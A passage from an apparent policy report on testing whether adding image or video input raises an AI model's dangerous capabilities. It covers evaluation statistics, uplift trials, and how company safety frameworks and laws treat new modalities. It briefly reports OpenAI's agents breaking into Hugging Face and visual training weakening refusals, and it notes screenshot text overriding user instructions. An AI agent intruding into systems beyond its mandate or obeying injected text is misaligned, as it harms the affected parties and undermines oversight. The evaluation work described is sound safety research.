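This mistake can be very large. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six visual tests without the images and without mentioning that the images were missing. One of the six was Video-MMMU, the test of learning from lectures described earlier. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and they often described the missing images in detail, as if they had seen them. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the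 X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading vision models and scored on average more than 10% higher than radiologists. The models could evidently work out many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

The instructions in the no-image condition also affect the score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they didn't mention the missing image. An assessor who used the guessing instruction's lower score as the baseline would overestimate what sight adds. It is fairest to try several instructions on practice tasks and use the one that gives the highest score.

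Some researchers replace the real picture with a blank or irrelevant one, and this choice can matter a lot. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), GPT-4o got 70.3% right on a test of possessive words with no image, 63.3% with an empty image and 26.6% with an unrelated one. Sight would therefore seem to add about 44 points more when measured against the unrelated image than against no image.

 

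For a decision about release, the right comparison is with no image, because that is what users of a text-only product have. A blank picture is more useful for studying how a model uses images. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) uses a black frame because it removes the content of the scene without changing the length of the model's input.

### Choosing the tasks and getting the best from the model

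Sight can help only with tasks that depend on something visible. For laboratory work, an assessor might ask the model to judge whether a sample looks right, recognise an unfamiliar instrument or find the mistake in a photographed set-up. Choosing the right DNA sequence from a list wouldn't belong on the test. If only a few questions in a broad exam are visual, the average score could hide a large effect on them.

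It also helps to include tasks where the effect of sight is known in advance. If the model can't read a large serial number in a photograph, the software may be shrinking or dropping the images. If a picture of a beach improves its arithmetic, the test has some other fault. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method by Kaplan that used such checks and a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Here, the assessor would run the no-image condition twice. Any difference between the two runs is due to chance, which gives an idea of how large a real effect must be to stand out.

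Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, has to be equally thorough in every condition. A model given pictures should get high resolution, several angles and a tool for enlarging details. A model given descriptions should be able to ask follow-up questions, since a text-only assistant can ask its user what colour a liquid is. If the assessor spends a month improving the picture condition and an afternoon on the description condition, the gap in performance will be partly due to the difference in effort.

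Refusals can completely hide an ability. GPT-4V's accuracy at naming people fell to 0% because OpenAI had trained it to refuse. To learn what a model can do, assessors therefore need a version without refusal training, and they should test the refusals separately.

### A worked example

Suppose an assessor gives a model 200 tasks, first without images and then with them. The numbers are invented:

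| | Solved with images | Not solved with images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without images | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Not solved without images | 28 | 112 | 140 |
| Total | 76 | 124 | 200 |

The model solves 30% of the tasks without images and 38% with them. The two results differ on 40 tasks, 28 of which the model solves only with images. If the difference were due to chance, each of the 40 would be equally likely to be solved only with images or only without them. We'd expect about 20 of each, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so 28 is about 2.5 standard deviations higher than expected.

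McNemar's test puts this into a formula. If $b$ is the number of tasks solved only with images and $c$ the number solved only without them, then

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(28-12)^2}{28+12} = 6.4$$

A value this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does. This correction gives 5.6 here, with a p-value just under 0.02. The other 160 tasks don't enter the formula because they had the same result both times.

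Now suppose the assessor forgets that the tasks were the same and compares 38% with 30% as if they came from two unrelated sets of 200:

$$z = \frac{0.38 - 0.30}{\sqrt{0.34 \times 0.66 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 1.7$$

Here 0.34 is the average success rate. The p-value is now about 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the assessor might report that images had no significant effect. But this calculation allows for the possibility that one set of tasks happened to be easier, which can't have happened here because both sets were the same.

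*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models, the unpaired formula needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as McNemar's test. In the example above, the unpaired comparison would need about 2.3 times as many tasks to be as precise.

Chance also affects the answers, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. An assessor can reduce this effect by running each task several times and averaging the scores. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging can cut the error of a paired comparison to between a quarter and a half of its original size. Each task then has an average score rather than a pass or fail, so the assessor would analyse the average difference per task instead of using McNemar's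 test.

### Showing that nothing changed

Showing that images make no difference is harder. Suppose the AI solved 20 tasks only with images and 20 only without them, so the measured effect is zero. The 95% confidence interval would still run from about −6 to +6 percentage points. To narrow it to ±3 points, the assessor would need roughly 850 tasks.

OpenAI says in a footnote that image input doesn't "meaningfully" alter the most dangerous capabilities, and it used the same word in 2024 about GPT-4o's voice. A developer can make such a claim testable by deciding in advance how large a change would be meaningful, then checking that the whole confidence interval for the measured change falls within that limit. Kaplan's method sets its limits in advance. A developer who set the limit after the test would be tempted to choose a number slightly larger than the result.

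The choice of limit depends on the harm. Three points might be fine for recognising mushrooms but far too many for a step that is the main obstacle to making a weapon.

### Why the gap isn't yet a risk

In the worked example, images raised the success rate by 8 points, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 14. This doesn't mean they raised the probability of harm by 8 points.

The test used only tasks where sight might matter, so the average effect on everything people do with the model is probably smaller. Someone who knows the subject has to read the 28 tasks solved only with images, because they could be trivial or could include the one step that stops most beginners. Even if they include that step, the people who would cause harm might have got past it with a YouTube video instead. Someone should also read the 12 tasks solved only without images, because a picture that misleads the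 model could cause accidents.

It also matters how many people try and how many the safeguards stop. As a rough calculation with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt some fraud that depends on one such task, and that refusals stop 90% of them from getting help. The extra successes are

$$1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.9) \times 0.08 = 8$$

If the same people used a model that never refused, the figure would be 80. The ability is the same in both cases.

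An assessor who tests 20 kinds of harm at the usual 0.05 threshold should expect about one false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims in studies with people, and the worked example would not meet it. That threshold makes sense for a scientific claim, but a developer deciding whether to delay a feature should sometimes act on weaker evidence, because missing a real effect could be much worse than a false alarm, which may only mean a few weeks of further testing.

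### Assigning sight to people

A model can solve a task from a photograph without helping the person who took it. To measure the effect of sight on people, researchers need to decide at random whose AI can see. The Active Site trial randomised access to AI, but not whether the AI could see. A trial of sight would need at least two groups using the same model, one that can send pictures or video and one that can only type. A third group with only the Internet would show how much access to the AI helps.

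Researchers should then compare everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they used the camera, because the people who send pictures may be those already in trouble.

Keeping the groups separate is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that participants assigned to work without AI may use it after hours, hear about it from others or encounter it in search results. In a trial measuring the effect of sight, someone in the text-only group could photograph a sample, have another AI describe it and paste in the description. Researchers can supply the devices and keep phones out of the laboratory, but they can't control what participants do at home. Any such leakage would tend to make sight look less useful than it is.

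*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also advises researchers to keep the same version of the model throughout a trial, because an update halfway through could help one group more than the other. But the result then applies to that version, and the developer may be selling a better one by the time a long trial ends.

Such a trial would also have to be large. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates without and with sight, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

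$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 people in each group at the usual threshold and about 650 at the stricter one. Even the smaller trial would be about five times the size of Active Site's. Having each person do the same task both with an AI that can see and with one that can't would require fewer people, but people learn from their first attempt, so this works only for short tasks where practice matters little.

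Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from their pilot at Los Alamos that studies like it shouldn't aim mainly for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They recommend recording in detail how each person succeeds or fails, including whether they used text, sound or pictures. They also suggest dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. This would show whether a camera helps people at the step where most get stuck. Small studies like this can show how sight helps, but they can't support a claim that it makes no meaningful difference.

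### Forecasting the effect of visual training

All these tests need a model that already exists, but a developer deciding whether to train on millions of hours of video would like an answer before paying for the training.

The developer can first train a pair of small models on the same text in the same order, give only one of them the video, and compare them on text-only tests, much as Wu and colleagues did with blanked-out pictures. It can then repeat this at several sizes and extrapolate the trend to the size it plans to build. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. A model with a hundredth of the parameters, trained on a hundredth of the data, costs about one ten-thousandth as much, so ten such models would add about 0.1% to the cost of the large run.

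The forecast can miss an ability that small models don't have yet. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. A small model gets each step right 50% of the time without video and 60% with it. Its chances of finishing are

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.1\%, \qquad 0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

Nobody would notice this difference in a test of 200 tasks. Suppose that a large model gets each step right 90% of the time without video and 95% with it. Its chances of completing the whole task are then 35% and 60%. Video helps less with each step than it did in the small model, but makes a large difference to the result. The developer could have predicted some of this by scoring individual steps, or by measuring how much probability the small model gave to the right answer.

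Forecasts can also be too high. A large model may learn from text what a small one could learn only from pictures, so the benefit of video may shrink as models grow. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the gain on spatial tests varied across model sizes with no clear trend, so a forecast based on two or three of those sizes could have varied widely depending on which were used. Developers also usually train a large model further after the main training run, for example by letting it practise using software, which could turn visual knowledge into a skill that none of the small models showed.

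A forecast is therefore more useful for planning than for approval. If it predicts a large gain in some dangerous skill, the developer can remove some of the video or prepare safeguards before training starts. If it predicts none, the developer should still test the large model at intervals during training. OpenAI gave its red teamers early versions of GPT-4o during development, so testing before training ends is practical.

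### Starting with what can be undone

No test will find every risk, so it makes sense to start with the changes that are easiest to reverse and to require better evidence for the others.

Image input is easiest to withdraw when it runs on a company's own servers. If people use it to find strangers' homes, the company can switch it off the same day, or turn off only the part that causes trouble. Switching it off can't undo the harm already done, and blind users who depend on the feature would lose it. A small pilot that grows in stages, like the one with Be My Eyes, limits both problems.

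A live feed is easy to switch off, but the system may already have recorded people without their consent, and users will still have the glasses or cameras they bought. OpenAI added inputs to GPT-4o in steps. The first ten red teamers used speech and text, the next 30 also had images, and live video came only in the last of four phases, when 65 people tested the model in the phone app. This let the company deal with simpler problems first. The phases don't show how much risk each input added, because the model, its safeguards and the number of testers also changed between them.

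Training on images or video is harder to reverse, because what the model learned is spread through its weights. The most reliable way to undo it is to return to a copy saved before the visual training, which loses everything the model learned afterwards. If the model was trained on images from the start, no such copy exists. OpenAI began early access and user testing of GPT-4V only after training had finished, so the results could influence how it released the feature but not whether it trained the model on images.

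Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model causes ten serious harms a month and the developer finds out after three months. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, it causes 30 harms before the developer stops it. If people have copies of the weights and use them for five years, it causes 600. The same test result therefore calls for much more caution when the developer plans to release the weights.

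As described earlier, someone who downloads a text-only model may be able to give it sight with little data. Before the developer publishes its weights, an assessor should therefore add a vision encoder to the model and run the three-condition test on the result.

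## When a new input channel must be assessed

No law or company policy clearly requires that test. Most rules for advanced AI call for a new assessment when a model becomes more capable or its developer uses a lot of computing power, and few mention the kinds of data the model takes in.

### OpenAI's "significant new features"

Developers write their own policies for the most severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. A shared element is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards.

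OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already dealt with. This includes every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding "significant new features".

Image input would surely be a significant new feature for a text-only product, but such a feature requires assessment only if it makes OpenAI's existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides doubtful cases. In 2023 OpenAI believed that image input made no meaningful difference to weapons risks. A committee that shared this belief could have decided that no assessment was needed, even though only an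 assessment could have shown whether the belief was right.

The thresholds cover some of the harms that sight might cause. OpenAI's biological and chemical category includes "assistance with laboratory work", so an AI that could watch a novice through a camera and coach them in the lab would count towards it. However, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a feature that helped stalkers find their victims would fall far below that level.

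The framework may change soon. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still using the framework on September 1, when it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's November page *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. A model can gain image input without moving between these stages.

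### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new modality (a kind of data, such as text, images or video) is evidence that a model has changed, but doesn't by itself require the company to repeat its full assessment. The company fully assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it first checks whether the model's abilities have changed materially, looking at characteristics "such as its provenance, size, modality" and its scores on general tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if this could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

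The timing of these checks also leaves a gap, because Google DeepMind makes them after post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run. A model may be able to take in images long before its users can send any, as happened with GPT-4V. Its developer could then switch on image input without a new training run to prompt a check. The original assessment might have covered images, but only if the assessors thought to include them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's policy, also criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

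Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of a newly released model only if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public. Adding image input to an existing model wouldn't qualify unless Anthropic judged the result to be that much more capable. Since a report can appear up to 30 days after the date it covers, a feature launched the day after that date might not be covered in a published report for about seven months.

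A trigger based only on capability can also miss a loss of safety. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, visual training badly weakened a model's refusals but did not make it significantly more capable. OpenAI's rule handles this case better, because the old report on safeguards would no longer describe the model.

### Anthropic's decision on computer use

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Under a new version of its policy, which had taken effect a week earlier, either of two conditions called for a comprehensive assessment, and neither mentioned new features. The first was that a model was notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power. The second was that six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

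Anthropic nevertheless assessed whether computer use increased the catastrophic risks in its policy. It concluded that the model, with the new skill, remained at AI Safety Level 2. The company's safety levels correspond to what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes as sets of technical and operational measures, so the result meant that the measures already in place were enough. Anthropic then gave an argument for releasing the skill early:

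1. Computer use mostly lets a model apply abilities it already has, so the main concern is present-day harm.
2. Future models may need stronger safeguards because they pose catastrophic risks, and computer use could make those risks worse.
3. It is therefore better to introduce the skill while models are weak and learn to handle its problems before the stakes are high.

Anthropic also addressed some lesser harms. It warned that text in a screenshot could override the user's instructions. With the US election two weeks away, it added monitoring for election-related requests and steered the model away from posting on social media.

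The argument is reasonable for problems that weak models already have. Hostile text on a web page can mislead even an agent that finishes few of its tasks, and a company can withdraw a feature that runs on its own servers. But lessons from weak models may not carry over to much stronger ones. In 2024 the model completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld when it worked from screenshots alone, far below what newer models score on a revised version of that test. Watching it fail would have revealed little about what someone could do with its successors. Customers also build products around a feature, which makes it harder to withdraw when a stronger model arrives.

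The Level 2 finding therefore applied only to that model. The risk added by computer use can grow as the underlying model improves, even if the feature stays the same.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already take in images before this release. The release let it act on what it saw, so a rule that applied only to new modalities would not have covered the change.

### European rules on inputs

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also add a model trained with less computation to this group, based on criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's "input and output modalities", size, test results and number of users.

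The act therefore covers inputs explicitly, but Annex XIII only helps the Commission decide which models face the stricter duties. Adding visual input doesn't by itself require a new assessment. Annex XI separately requires developers to record the modality of a model's inputs and outputs in their technical documentation. A developer that added image input would have to update this record, although many open-source models are exempt.

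The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are narrower. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can produce language, or produce images or video from text. This criterion depends on outputs, so a text model that gains image input but still produces only text keeps the same status.

The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the act, comes closer to requiring a fresh assessment. Signatories agree to test models in the modalities relevant to each systemic risk. They also agree to reassess a model if something materially undermines their reasons for considering its risks acceptable, such as a material change in its abilities or in how people use it.

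OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, describes how the company follows this code and California's law. Under the framework, OpenAI may update a model's safety report if further training materially changes the model's capabilities, or if new uses or integrations materially increase risk. Image input could fall under either condition, but isn't among the examples. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

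The same document provides for lighter tests after an updated model is released, or when there is reason to believe that the model's risk profile may have materially changed. These conditions would suit image input well, since a developer needn't first show that the risk has increased. However, OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run the tests.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

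The report must list the model's output modalities, but not its input modalities. If a text model gained sight, its report would list "text" both before and after the change.

The act doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires the larger companies to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model has been. OpenAI presents its governance framework as the one California requires, but gives no separate criterion for substantial modification. Its criteria for updating a report apply to models subject to the EU law. Anthropic handles California's requirements in a separate document.

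Even if image input counted as a substantial modification, the act would mainly require the developer to publish information. The larger companies must summarise the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, so the developer would again decide how closely to assess image input.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, including the duty to publish information about new and substantially modified models. New York is therefore likely to face the same question about what counts as a substantial modification.

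### The cost of adding sight to someone else's model

All these rules apply most clearly to the company that built the model, but other people can add sight to a model once its weights are public. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

A modification can fall far below this. For LLaVA-1.5, published in 2023, researchers from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft attached an existing vision encoder to Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2. They joined the two with a two-layer connector and trained the result on about 1.2 million examples, which took about 26 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

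Meta trained the original model on about 2 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the original compute was about

$$6 \times (1.3 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.56 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

An A100 can perform at most about $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ of the relevant operations a second. Even if all eight had run at full speed throughout, adding sight would have taken

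$$26 \times 3600 \times 8 \times (3.12 \times 10^{14}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is 0.15% of the original compute, less than a two-hundredth of the amount that would make the modifier a new provider. The share of processor time is even lower, at 0.06%. Meta reported about 369,000 A100 hours for the original model, and adding sight took about 208.

A regulator might object that this leaves out the compute used to train the vision encoder. OpenAI trained that encoder, a version of CLIP, and reported that its largest model of this type took 12 days to train on 256 V100 processors. At the processors' maximum speed, that is about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

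| What the regulator counts | FLOP | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Adding sight | $2.3 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.15% |
| Adding sight and training the encoder | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 21% |
| The one-third threshold | $5.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 33% |

The total is still under a third, although these figures overstate the compute by assuming the processors never waited for data. For larger language models, the encoder's share would usually be much smaller.

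More extensive training to add vision may not reach the threshold either. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 text models on about 36 trillion tokens and used roughly 2.2 trillion more to add vision to the series. If the models are of similar size, that is about 6% of the original compute. The threshold didn't apply to Alibaba because it was modifying its own models, but another company could have done the same amount of training without becoming a new provider.

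Crossing the threshold wouldn't always lead to a risk assessment. Llama 2 was trained with far less than the $10^{25}$ FLOP at which the law presumes systemic risk. A new provider of a model that size would have duties such as documenting it and respecting copyright, but wouldn't have to assess systemic risks.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model with open weights, is well above that level. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so someone would have to train it on more than 5 trillion additional tokens to reach a third of that amount. If the 1.2 million LLaVA examples averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would supply about 2.4 billion tokens, less than 1/2,000 of the additional tokens needed.

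The one-third rule is only an indication. The underlying test in the guidelines is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission could decide that adding sight does. But people who modify a model will probably check the one-third threshold first, and by that measure they are far from having any new duties.

California's law is also unlikely to cover someone who attaches an encoder to another company's model. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself used or intends to use, and attaching an encoder takes very little.

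### Should sight trigger an assessment by itself?

The main argument for a specific duty to assess new input channels is that developers know in advance when they will add image input, but can't know whether it increases a dangerous ability until they test for it. If a developer attaches an image encoder to a frozen language model, text-only tests will give the same results as before, apart from chance. A duty triggered by a rise in those scores would therefore never apply, however useful image input was to a malicious user.

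A specific duty would also require the developer to recheck its refusals and filters. Their failures may lead to fraud or stalking long before they lead to a catastrophe.

The first objection to requiring an assessment is that it would be expensive and slow. A proper trial of whether an AI's ability to see helps people with laboratory work could need hundreds of participants and take months. Requiring such a trial for every new input would hold back useful products, including some that blind people depend on. Large developers might also treat the requirement as paperwork, and small ones might drop the feature.

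A first check could be much cheaper, though. An assessor might run a model ten times on each of 200 tasks in each of the three conditions described earlier. Those 6,000 runs would cost $6,000 at an assumed dollar each. Writing and grading the tasks would cost more, but only a worrying result would need to lead to a trial with people. Developers have accepted longer delays than this check should take. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring also has a computing overhead of about 20%.

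Critics could also point out that triggers based on ability are enough for companies that already test their models thoroughly with pictures. Most leading models now take in images from the start, so a duty limited to new modalities would rarely apply to them, and it would miss changes like computer use. The duty would work better if it also covered live feeds and new ways for a model to act on what it sees. Regulators would then have to exclude minor changes, because requiring an assessment for every higher-resolution camera or new app would produce many reports that go unread.

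On balance, a short mandatory check seems justified for models that are already near a dangerous threshold, with a full assessment only if the check finds a problem. For open models, the original developer should be mainly responsible, since regulators can't realistically follow everyone who downloads the weights. OpenAI already says that its tests should include fine-tuning if it plans to release a model's weights. Attaching a vision encoder would be a natural addition to those tests, and the developer would need to do it only once before publishing each model.
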